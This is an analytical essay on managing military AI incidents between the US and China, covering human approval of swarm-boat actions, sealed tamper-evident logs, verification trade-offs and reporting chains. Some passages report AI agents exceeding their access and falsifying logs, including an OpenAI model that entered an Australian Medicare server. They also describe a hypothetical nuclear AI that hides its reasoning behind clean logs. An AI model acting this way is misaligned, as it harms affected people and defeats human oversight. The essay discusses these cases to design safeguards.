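The order to commanders should name the acts it covers, including firing, ramming and jamming another state's vessel, because the word "weapon" may not cover the boats, which carried no weapons and did their damage with their hulls. It should say that one named officer authorises one act against one vessel and that the permission expires after a few minutes. Otherwise, a careless reading of the pledge would allow a standing permission for a whole week. The order should also define peacetime. If each side may decide privately that peacetime is over, the pledge will lapse during a crisis, when the two sides need it most. A better rule would stay in force until one government tells the other that it no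 longer applies.

Navies will ask for an exception for defensive guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and they should get it, because a ship could be lost while waiting for an officer's approval. The exception should cover only firing at incoming missiles. If it covers "self-defence" in general, the software's owner will be able to call the ramming self-defence.

Someone with authority also has to issue the rule, because a statement in a television interview is not a military order. Congress could do it by law. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgement as the US military adopts AI. Neither has passed. He also reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A new command has to write its procedures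 from scratch, and adding such a rule then would be easier than changing established habits later.

Software that the navy has told to block intruders may steer a boat into one without any intention to ram. Engineers can test for distance more easily than for intention, so the system requirement could be that no boat comes within 200 metres of a foreign vessel until the operator approves. If the operator doesn't answer, the boat would hold its distance, and if the radio link fails, it would turn back.

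The operator's screen would need a position source that the boats don't share. This could be the control ship's radar, if it has the range, or an inertial system, which calculates position from the boat's own movements. When the two sources disagree by more than a set margin, the screen should warn her and the software should stop sending requests, which would have mattered at 03:40.

The operator also needs enough time to judge each request. A vessel approaching at 30 knots covers one nautical mile in two minutes. If she receives approval requests from three boats at once, she has forty seconds for each, and if she receives them from all twelve, she has ten. The requirement should therefore limit how many boats one operator supervises, or how many requests can reach her at once. Admirals will dislike such a limit, since much of a swarm's appeal is that it needs few people.

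To find out whether operators refuse bad requests, testers have to send them some. In a simulator, testers could mix in requests from boats that have left their area or mistaken a patrol boat for a smuggler. If operators refuse all of 59 such requests, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true refusal rate is at least 95 per cent. Operators who refused only 95 per cent of bad requests would have just under a 5 per cent chance of refusing 59 in a row (0.95 to the power of 59). If operators made one mistake, the testers would need 93 bad requests to support the same claim. Showing a refusal rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 bad requests without a mistake.

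The test can give misleading results in at least two ways. An operator who refuses every request would pass, so the testers also have to count the good requests she refuses. She will also be more alert if half the requests are bad than she would be on a quiet night in the third week of a patrol. If only one request in fifty is bad, a test with 59 bad requests needs 2,950 requests in all, which takes about 49 hours at a minute each. A crew would have to spread the test over many ordinary watches, and the results would then measure the crew more than any one member.

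Some of the bad requests should come with false positions on the screen. If the screen is always right, the test checks the operator's attention but not whether the second position source helps the operator catch a false position.

For each request from the software, the log should record what was requested and why, what the screen showed at that moment, who answered, when, and what the answer was. The log should also include unanswered requests. Each entry should name the software version, because an update can change how the boats behave and invalidate earlier test results.

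These log entries let an auditor investigate Sun's worry that human control may be merely formal. Sun wants governments to be able to demonstrate that the control is real. An operator who has approved 2,000 requests in a row, taking two seconds over each, is probably not exercising much control, though it is also possible that all 2,000 requests were sound. To tell the difference, the navy could insert harmless fake requests into ordinary watches, but an operator might then mistake a real emergency for a drill. The log lets a navy's own auditors check whether it has kept the pledge, but proving this to a rival who cannot see the log is harder.

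A contractor complicates all four steps. If a company trains the model that classifies ships, the navy may not know what the latest update changed, and only the company's staff may be able to explain a mistake. The government's pledge to its rival then depends partly on a firm that is not a party to it. The contract should require the firm to announce every update before installing it and to keep its share of the records for as long as the navy keeps its own. It should also state whether the firm may switch off or restrict the model during an operation. Such a restriction could act as a safeguard, but a commander who first learns of it at sea will treat it as a malfunction.

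### Leaving the rival's nuclear command alone

Kahl would add to the Lima sentence a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the sensors, networks and people through which leaders receive warning of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces. This would address a gap in the original, which does not protect the information a president receives. A president who decides on the basis of corrupted warnings has only nominal control over the decision.

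A pledge not to use AI to interfere with warning networks is much harder to turn into a requirement than the pledge on routine encounters. A victim who finds an intruder in a warning network may be able to study the code, but can seldom tell whether an AI agent or a person was directing the intrusion. The pledge would be easier to check if it banned interference by any means, since nobody would then have to prove that AI took part, but it is doubtful that either government would give up that much. The two governments also disagree about the facts of hacking in general. In Lima, Xi said there was no evidence for American claims of cyberattacks from China, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Two years later, Bessent was blaming Chinese models for attacks that use AI.

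"Interfere" would need a definition as well. Copying files from a warning network leaves the warnings intact, but the network's owner cannot be sure that the intruder won't come back to alter them. A pledge that allows spying therefore allows the step that looks most like preparation for an attack, but intelligence agencies on both sides will oppose a pledge that forbids spying.

For engineers whose government has made the pledge, the simplest safeguard for an AI agent that works in foreign networks is a list of networks it may not enter. But neither government will give the other a list of its nuclear command networks, because an attacker could use it to find targets. Each side would have to write the list from its own intelligence, which will be incomplete and sometimes wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no orders to go there, so an agent could break the pledge even if nobody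 wanted it to.

A more realistic requirement would be that an agent that finds signs it is inside a nuclear command network must stop, change nothing, keep its log and alert its operators. Testers can build imitation networks containing such signs and count how often the agent stops. After a real alert, the agent's government has to decide whether to tell the rival, which may already have found the intrusion and be deciding what it means.

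## Recording a failure and proving it to a rival

A government that reports an accident has to find out what happened and then convince a rival that suspects it of lying. Good logs help its engineers investigate, but they do much less to convince the rival, because the government can rewrite its own logs.

### What the log has to contain

To tell a malfunction from an order, investigators must reconstruct what the software received, what it decided and what people told it to do. For the twelve boats, that takes five kinds of record:

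| Record | Question it helps to answer | In the swarm case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Did the software act on false information? | The raw satellite signal, radar and camera data, as well as the position the software calculated from them |
| Model version and settings | Which software made the decision, and who last changed it? | The version of the classifier, the edges of the patrol area, the rule on blocking intruders |
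| Commands | Did anyone order this? | Every instruction from the ship, headquarters or the contractor |
| Approvals | Did a human agree to it? | Requests, answers, and requests that nobody answered |
| Communications | Could a human have stopped it? | The strength of the radio link, and messages that never arrived |

Settings deserve as much attention in the record as commands, because a captain could cause a ramming by moving the edge of the patrol area the evening before, without giving any order on the night itself.

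The hardest thing to prove is that nobody gave an order. A log that shows no commands is evidence of this only if it covers every route by which a command could reach the boats, including the contractor's maintenance link. Numbering all messages consecutively helps, because deleting one leaves a gap. The recorder also needs its own clock, because many systems take both time and position from navigation satellites. The signal that misled the boats about their position could also have put the wrong times in their log.

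The AI should not be able to edit the record. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a hypothetical nuclear command system that shows its operators logs of flawless authentication while its hidden reasoning moves towards a pre-emptive strike. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did try to falsify logs. A separate device should therefore store the inputs and outputs, and investigators should treat a model's explanation of its own conduct as one more output.

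In his reply to Sisson, Sun expects error logs and regular assessment reports to help separate failures caused by a model's limits from those caused by unexpected outside factors. This takes logs from many patrols, because one night's log could not show how the error rate changes with conditions. Suppose the swarm's software wrongly classed a vessel as an intruder in 3 of 400 encounters with a good satellite signal and in 30 of 100 with a poor one. The error rate rises from 0.75 to 30 per cent, so engineers should look first at how the software handles a poor signal.

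### What investigators can know in minutes, days and months

The engineers on the control ship can tell within minutes whether a command left the operator's console and which version of the software was running. They cannot yet rule out that an order reached the boats by another route.

Within days, investigators can recover the boats and read their recorders, collect the contractor's part of the log, and ask what other ships in the area received. If receivers on a dozen ships drifted at 03:10, the fault was not in the boats' equipment. Jamming and solar weather both remain possible until someone compares the drift with solar observations and intercepted radio signals.

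Over months, engineers can replay the night's events in a laboratory by feeding the recorded inputs to the same version of the software. If the simulated boats ram the patrol boat every time, the engineers can trace the fault. If it happens in one run out of fifty, they may never find a cause that would satisfy an outsider. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI models fail in ways that are hard to explain simply or fix reliably. They argue that a state that can neither explain an accident convincingly nor guarantee against another will lose its rival's trust.

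Even with a complete record, investigators may not be able to divide the blame clearly between people and machines. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, lists several causes. The ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later identified it correctly, but the crew kept to the first reading. The commander of a nearby ship had rightly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and kept quiet. An investigator who had only the final classification would have blamed the crew alone, so a log should keep every reading in order, including those the system later corrected.

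### Why a rival would believe any of it

Suppose the rival's commanders initially think the ramming was as likely to be an accident as an attack. When the owner sends evidence, they can estimate how many times more likely the owner would be to send it after an accident than after an attack, and multiply their odds of an accident by that ratio. A bare assurance that it was an accident has a ratio of about one, because a guilty government would give it too, so it leaves the commanders at roughly even odds.

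Suppose an honest owner could produce a certain record nine times in ten, and a lying owner only once in ten. Commanders who thought an accident was 50 per cent likely before seeing the record should then be 90 per cent confident that it was one. If they had started at 10 per cent, because the two navies had been threatening each other all week, the same record would raise their confidence only to 50 per cent. Evidence that would settle the matter in a quiet month may therefore not be enough when tensions are high.

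The ratio tends to stay low because of Kahl's double distinguishability problem, which is the difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI and AI-enabled platforms from ordinary ones. He raises it as an obstacle to arms control, but it also affects accident reports. After the ramming, the rival has radar tracks, some debris and perhaps one of the boats. This evidence will seldom show whether software or a human operator was steering at 03:45, so a navy that rams a ship on purpose can blame its AI.

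Handing over the software would not settle the matter either. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, observed that changing a software setting might make a remotely controlled weapon fully autonomous, and they considered it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no such option. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added that even clearly written software is hard to read, and that its owner may obscure it on purpose. The two physicists concluded that inspectors should look for evidence of human control in each use of force instead of trying to prove that a weapon cannot act alone.

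### The price of showing more

The owner could raise the ratio by showing more, but the rival would learn something about the owner's radar, software or habits from every additional file. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. A deal must let each side see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it gains an advantage in a war. If the trade-off is severe, no level of openness meets both conditions.

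In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The effort costs k. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than under punishment, S is what the two states together save by keeping the deal, and δ, a little below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheating state could lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

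This example uses invented values of δ = 0.95, S = 20, G = 60 and k = 1. For a weapon that takes years to build, such as a battleship, λ is set at 0.1. The right side is then 4.7 and the left side is 1.9 + 17.1τ, so the deal holds if τ is at least about 0.16. For a software switch, λ is set at 1. The right side is then 56 and the left side is 19, so the deal fails. τ no longer matters, because there are no preparations to detect. The switch case stretches the model, since Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small, and Gubrud and Altmann think that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need large test programmes that are difficult to hide. But when the change is as small as a switch, a rival has to rely on evidence of what a weapon did.

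In the historical cases, agreement on inspections depended heavily on what else inspectors would see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of anything so large. Aircraft were harder to limit this way because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models. France insisted on inspections for any deal on air or ground forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

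In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him personally, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of sites linked to his security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A navy that refuses to release its log may likewise be protecting details of its radar, and its rival may draw the wrong conclusion.

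In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify compliance without exposing unrelated secrets, during the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It later proposed closely monitoring a single production facility, with a sensor that would reveal whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not the technical details of other missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe equipment that distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had the same exterior, by measuring neutrons. Someone designing a proof for the swarm needs an equivalent that can answer a question such as "did an order to ram leave this console between 03:40 and 03:50?" without revealing anything else.

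### Statements, signals, test records and extracts

A bare statement exposes almost nothing and gives the rival almost no proof. A government can strengthen it with a costly signal, an act that a lying government would be less willing to take. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyses such signals for a different problem, how the United States could assure rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One kind it discusses is tying hands, where a state arranges to suffer consequences if it breaks its word, for example by making a promise in public.

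After the ramming, the navy could order all its swarms back to harbour by morning so that the rival's satellites can count them there. A government that planned to follow the ramming with an attack would lose its advantage by recalling them, but one that only wanted to cripple a patrol boat and deny responsibility would lose little. The recall therefore helps the rival rule out the start of a campaign, which is what its destroyer commanders most need to know, but not a single deliberate provocation.

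Patell and Guest warn that a state's intentions change with the people in office, so a signal may not remain credible for long. This is a serious problem for a promise that an accident won't happen again, but less of a problem for an explanation of the accident itself, because the rival wants to know what the state intended at 03:45 that morning.

Kahl proposes that the two governments exchange testing and evaluation records, which would be a different sort of evidence because the owner writes them before the accident. If the rival has known for a year that the boats tend to stray when their satellite signal is poor, it will find a report that they strayed more plausible. It would also help if each side told the other what kinds of logs its systems keep, so that the rival knows what to ask for after an accident. Shoker and colleagues note that AI companies are often willing to publish safety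 evaluations because these are separate from the research that makes models perform better. Armed forces could similarly separate information about how they test their weapons from information about how well the weapons work.

Failures are harder to disclose safely. A rival that learns that false satellite signals send the boats off course also learns how to divert them. Exchanging only principles and paperwork, as Kahl proposes, is safer but does little to show what happened on a particular night. A government can also stage an accident that matches its own test records.

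Extracts from the log give more direct evidence of the event, but the owner selects them and could release the ten minutes in which nobody gave an order while withholding the hour before, when someone did. Extracts are more convincing if the rival chooses the minutes, or if they cover things that the rival also measured. The patrol boat's radar will have recorded the approaching boats' courses, so a forger would have to match a track he has never seen. Sun similarly says that crisis channels should include technical means to distinguish real failures from hostile acts.

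### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann wrote their proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. They designed it for a treaty that would ban such weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. The proposal is meant to make it possible to prove, after an attack, that a particular person ordered the attack.

The system would record the video and other data on the operator's screen, her hands on the controls, and the commands the console received. It would also record codes that identify the operator and the commander responsible for her, perhaps stored on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work. The data from just before and during target selection and the order to fire would become the primary record of the engagement. The state that owns the weapon would keep this record.

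A "glass box" at the console, whose hardware and software anyone may study, would compute a short code called a hash from the record and store it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the pair a use of force identifier. If anyone later altered even one bit of the record, its hash would no longer match. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the identifiers into a repository. Someone who broke into the repository could not read the records from the identifiers.

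A second glass box would sit on the weapon. It would detect the firing of a gun or missile, note the time, and store a hash of the weapon's data. The console would also send its identifier to the weapon over their ordinary radio link. If the weapon holds the identifier and the order has an earlier time than the shot, the weapon was in contact with that console and the order could have caused the shot. When suspicion arises, the treaty organisation would ask for the record, and the state would reveal selected details that the organisation could check against the hash. Gubrud (2014) adds that the organisation might also open a quota of records at random.

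The swarm fits this scheme awkwardly because its owner wants to prove that nobody gave an order. The boxes on the two boats would record an impact but no identifier from the console. Under Gubrud and Altmann's treaty, that would be evidence of a violation, since a machine used force without a human decision. On an incident channel, the same evidence would support the owner's claim that the collision was an accident. A navy might therefore hesitate to install the boxes unless its government had agreed with the rival to treat a missing order as a failure to be explained rather than a crime. The boxes would also have to detect collisions, because a sensor designed to detect gunfire would not register a ramming.

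Gubrud and Altmann offered their plan as a conceptual sketch, and a year later Gubrud wrote that it had received little recognition. The plan needs a treaty organisation, which two rivals may not have, though they could carry out one part of it, sealing records with hashes, without one.

### Sealing 1,024 records

A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, changing one bit gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A government can give its rival the code today, as a cryptographic commitment, and show the file next year so the rival can check that the two match.

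Short log entries need some extra protection. There are few plausible versions of an entry such as "03:41, boat 7, no command", so the rival could hash every version and see which one matches. If there were a million versions, a laptop would need about a second. The recorder therefore adds a random number r of 32 bytes to each record m and computes

c = SHA-256(r, m)

The rival would now have to guess r as well, out of 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. To prove the record later, the owner hands over r and m, and the rival recomputes c.

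A patrol produces thousands of records, and the owner may want to show only one, which a hash tree makes possible. Suppose there are 1,024 records, each with its own random number. The recorder hashes each record together with its number, joins the resulting codes in pairs, and hashes each pair to get 512 codes. It repeats the pairing and hashing, halving the number of codes each time, until one 32-byte code remains after ten rounds. The owner deposits only that code.

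To open one record, the owner sends the rival the record, its random number, its place in the tree and ten sibling hashes, one for each round. Each sibling is the code that the recorder joined to the record's own branch in that round. The siblings take up 10 × 32 = 320 bytes. The rival hashes the record, joins the result to the first sibling and hashes again, then repeats this with each remaining sibling. If the final result equals the deposited code, nobody has changed the record since the deposit. The other 1,023 records remain secret.

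Without a tree, the owner would have to deposit all 1,024 codes, but these take up only about 33 kilobytes, so the saving is trivial for a small log. A more important benefit is that the deposit is the same size whatever happened that night. The saving is significant for a million records, because opening one takes twenty sibling codes (640 bytes), while a full list of codes would take up 32 megabytes.

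The twelve boats could fill such a tree on a fixed schedule. If each boat writes one record every ten seconds, 85 records from each make 1,020 and take just over fourteen minutes. The four remaining places would hold the control ship's records of commands, approvals, communications and settings. A navy that wanted to fake an innocent log of the ramming would have at most about fourteen minutes before the next deposit, so it would have to finish before anyone had told the head of government.

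A record can match the deposited code and still have been false when the recorder sealed it. The swarm's log, for example, would contain the false satellite positions. A navy that planned the ramming could feed its own boats a false signal, and the log would then be an accurate record of a staged accident. A match also does not prove that the log is complete, since an order could have gone out over a telephone that no recorder covers. Fixed places in the tree prevent the owner from quietly leaving a record out, but the owner can still fill a place with something false. Sealing therefore protects against lies made up after the event, but the rival still needs its own radar tracks and spies to guard against planned ones.

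A navy could begin sealing its logs without a treaty by sending the codes to the rival's embassy or printing them in a newspaper. It should send them at the same times every day, even when the boats are in harbour, or the rival will learn when they are at sea. It should also consider beforehand which records it would be willing to open, because once the rival holds the codes, it knows the records exist, and a refusal to open the one for 03:45 will look like guilt, as Iraq's refusals did.

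### Inspection, and research on AI agreements

Unlike a sealed record, inspectors could check that the recorder works, look for a second radio that bypasses it, and interview the operator. But they would also see more than any other method would reveal. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease this trade-off by reporting only whether a state has complied. Both states would have to trust the third party, however, and the United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq for its own intelligence. A joint investigation body would face the same suspicion.

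Most current research on verifying AI agreements is about the computers that train large models, and only some of it would help after an accident at sea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility. Most of the highly feasible ones help with monitoring or administrative enforcement, while those most necessary for a treaty, such as meters built into chips and proofs of how a model was trained, are still in research and development. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on AI research, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, and accepts that some are not ready for use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. It covers specialised AI chips but not ordinary processors, so it may well not apply to the computer inside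 an uncrewed boat.

Export controls offer a testing ground for verification methods. Comparing a buyer's declared use of its chips with its line of business is a relatively established check, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies sell are still novel, and more invasive.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is the closest work to a sealed log. It presents a way to fingerprint all data entering and leaving a cluster of AI computers without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The fingerprints give raw evidence of what the declared machines did, but they do not cover undeclared machines, much as a sealed log does not cover calls made on an unrecorded telephone.

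In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that better technology will remove the trade-off. He expects AI to make both sides better at drawing conclusions from small amounts of data, so states will release less, leaving more doubt and prompting demands for more access. He asks designers for "filterability", meaning that a state can verify which information it released and that nothing else got out. He says it "remains conjecture" whether anyone can achieve this against a rival government, at least for monitoring large computing clusters.

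| Method | What exists | What people have only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and costly signal | Any government can make a statement or recall its boats | An agreement on which signals count as evidence of an accident |
| Testing and evaluation records | AI companies publish some safety evaluations | Kahl's exchange between the United States and China |
| Log extracts | An owner can release them whenever it likes | Letting the rival choose the minutes |
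| Cryptographic commitment | Hash functions and hash trees, in everyday civilian use | Glass boxes on weapons, and regular deposits between rivals |
| Inspection | Precedents for missiles, as under the INF Treaty | Inspection of AI-enabled weapons after an accident |

Governments have to decide how much evidence is enough, because no instrument can do it for them. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that neither number came from a seismologist and that each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. If two governments wait until after a ramming to discuss what would convince them, they will have the same argument with destroyers an hour away. They could instead agree in advance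 that after a collision at sea, the owner will open its sealed records for the hour before and the hour after and recall its other swarms, and that the rival will keep its ships where they are while it checks the records.

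## Getting an alert from the operator to the national leadership

Sealed records and recalled boats can persuade a rival only if it knows there has been an accident. The news first has to pass from the person who notices the accident, through several layers of her government, to someone with the authority to tell a foreign state. People at each layer can delay it, usually for defensible reasons.

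### Who can hold up the message

For the twelve boats, the path has six steps.

| Step | How the message may suffer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She waits for a second sign before she reports | Her screen looks normal, and she fears blame for not halting the boats |
| Unit (the ship's captain) | He writes "contact between vessels" instead of "ramming" | His own handling of the patrol is in question |
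| Command (fleet headquarters) | Staff ask for the log before they pass anything on | They would rather be late than wrong |
| Ministry | Lawyers and press officers rewrite the report | An admission may bring claims for damages |
| Leader's office | An aide lets the head of government sleep until the facts are firmer | He is supposed to protect her time |
| Decision to tell the rival | She waits until she has briefed her own parliament or allies | She does not want them to hear it from the rival |

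Small changes in wording at each level can delay an alert. If the captain reports "contact", headquarters may summarise it as a navigational incident, and an aide who reads that at 04:30 will reasonably wait until morning to pass it on. A simple remedy is to attach the operator's original words to every later summary. The unit should also report to fleet headquarters and a national duty desk at the same time, so that no single officer can stop the report. Some events warrant an even shorter path. Sisson told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

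### The rocket that Norway had announced

On 21 December 1994 Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three research rockets that scientists planned to launch from Andøya, in the north of the country, between 15 January and 10 February. The ministry gave the daily launch hours and the areas where each stage would fall. It asked the ambassadors to inform their national authorities and said they need not reply. The scientists notified thirty countries, including Russia, according to a history page of the US military's European Command.

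When the largest of the rockets, a four-stage Black Brant XII, took off on 25 January 1995, the Russian radar crews had not been told about it. On radar it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. While it was still in flight, President Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the general staff activated the briefcases that connect them to Russia's nuclear forces. Russian observers soon established that the rocket was heading away from their airspace. EUCOM notes that reports differ greatly on whether Yeltsin came close to authorising an attack, so the episode is better evidence of how a launch notice can fail to reach radar crews than of how near the world came to nuclear war.

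Accounts also differ on where the notice stopped. According to the American Nuclear Museum, a bureaucratic error most likely kept it from reaching officials in Russia. EUCOM says Russia had the information but nobody passed it on to the radar technicians. Officials may also have read the notice and seen nothing unusual in it, since more than 600 rockets had already been launched from Andøya, all of them smaller.

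A designer can guard against all of these failures without knowing which one happened. An acknowledgement would have shown the ministry in Oslo whether its note had reached Moscow, but the ministry had told the embassies they did not need to send one. A standing rule in Moscow could have sent every launch notice to the radar crews' duty desk. The ministry could also have warned in the note that this rocket would look different on radar from earlier ones.

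The Russian government had 35 days to pass the message on, which was enough time, but the launch window was too wide to be much use to a radar crew. It ran for seven hours a day over 27 days, or 189 hours in all. A second, short notice on the morning of the launch would have told the crew when to look. The museum quotes a Russian journalist who described officers so tired at the end of a shift that they could not feel their hands or feet, so the notice would have needed to be very simple.

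### The missile that India had not announced

In March 2022 the problem was on India's side. On 9 March an unarmed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan according to Businessworld. It damaged some civilian property but killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back.

India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch in a press statement on 11 March, when Pakistan had already had the wreckage for two days. Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* reports that the ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and ordered a high-level inquiry. A missile flying faster than sound covers 124 kilometres in seven minutes at most, so a warning could hardly have arrived before the crash. But a launch crew knows immediately that its missile has gone,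 so India could have told Pakistan within a quarter of an hour that the launch was unintended and that no more missiles would follow.

India then changed its explanation. On 23 August the Indian Air Force announced that three officers had caused the launch by departing from standard procedure. The three lost their jobs, Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes. In March 2024 the air force gave the Delhi High Court more detail. Its inquiry had heard 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. Samaa TV, citing the Indian broadcaster NDTV, reported that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box and that the commander of a road convoy had failed to ensure they were disconnected before the convoy moved.

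These versions are compatible, because a plug that someone forgot to pull out is both a technical fault and a human one, but to a suspicious neighbour they look like a changing story. Pakistan rejected what it called India's "purported closure" of the matter and asked for a joint investigation, according to Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*. A Pakistani study by Atia Ali Kazmi rules out an accident and considers deliberate targeting most likely. One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, has told the court that the air force's account is misleading and conceals facts, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). Kazmi writes that his lawsuit deepened the controversy. The ministry could have avoided revising its account by leaving the cause open on 11 March.

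The dismissals may lead the next crew that launches a missile by mistake to spend its first half hour preparing a defence rather than reporting the launch. Businessworld reported that the missile went off during an exercise that an inspection team was auditing, so the people who had to report it were already under scrutiny. When Sharma challenged his dismissal, the government told the court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation and that India "stood embarrassed before the international community", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. It is understandable that a government in that position punished someone, but armed forces can reduce the risk of delayed reports by treating a prompt report as a strong point in an officer's favour, whatever she did beforehand.

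### When a company knows first

Participants in the consultations that Afina summarised said private companies have a "decisive role" in military AI, which includes maintaining systems after delivery. An engineer at the contractor, who is outside the chain of command, could therefore be the first to notice a fault in the swarm's classifier. A civilian case from 2026 shows how slowly such a person's knowledge can reach a head of government.

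In June OpenAI was running an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model found a way to run commands on a server that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June and the company's notice to 10 September, 84 days later. The gap is 83 days on Australian time, because it was already 19 June in Canberra when the model got in.

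The prime minister's office waited even longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents a minister tabled in parliament.

| Period | Days | Where the news was |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nowhere, until OpenAI's security team recorded the breach during a review of past runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | Inside OpenAI |
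| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Inside the Australian government |

The first period, before anyone noticed the intrusion, was the longest. An Australian reporting law could not have shortened it, because nobody yet knew there was anything to report. Australia's own systems had also missed the intrusion, and Albanese promised to investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

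OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Despite the wait, the notice was still inaccurate. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

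The government's nine days began when OpenAI's email arrived in an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and staff opened it 35 and a half hours later in a daily sweep. They then checked that the vulnerability was real, as they would with any such report. They finished on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, the same day. They did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the company had offered a briefing in its first email. This would have been a reasonable way to handle a leaky website, but the label had put the message in the wrong queue. A report of an AI agent in a naval network could be misrouted in the same way.

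According to Bot Mutiny, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September but said that Altman did not mention the breach. When the news reached Canberra's political offices, staffers worried that the company might announce the breach before the government was ready to. In a military crisis, the same worry could easily delay a message to the rival state.

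Lee and Hedlin found gaps in company reporting in both countries. The United States has no specific federal reporting duty, and supervision in China is divided. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese server, the company could keep the matter to itself without breaking any such duty, and Washington would then have nothing to send to Beijing.

According to VOA, Paul Triolo argued that both governments first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expected them to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

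For accidents like the Medicare breach, he is right that national laws should come first. Reporting military accidents doesn't require a new law, because an admiral can already order a captain to report them. The two governments could start an incident channel that first covers collisions and border crossings by their own forces, then add company incidents as each country passes its law. Until then, contracts can cover some company incidents. A navy can require the firm that maintains its swarm to report any serious fault to the national duty desk within minutes, without first clearing the report with the firm's lawyers.

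Australia is trying to write such a law. In November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the published review only asks officials to consider reporting requirements and sets no start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a planned regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government. Companies that report in time should receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

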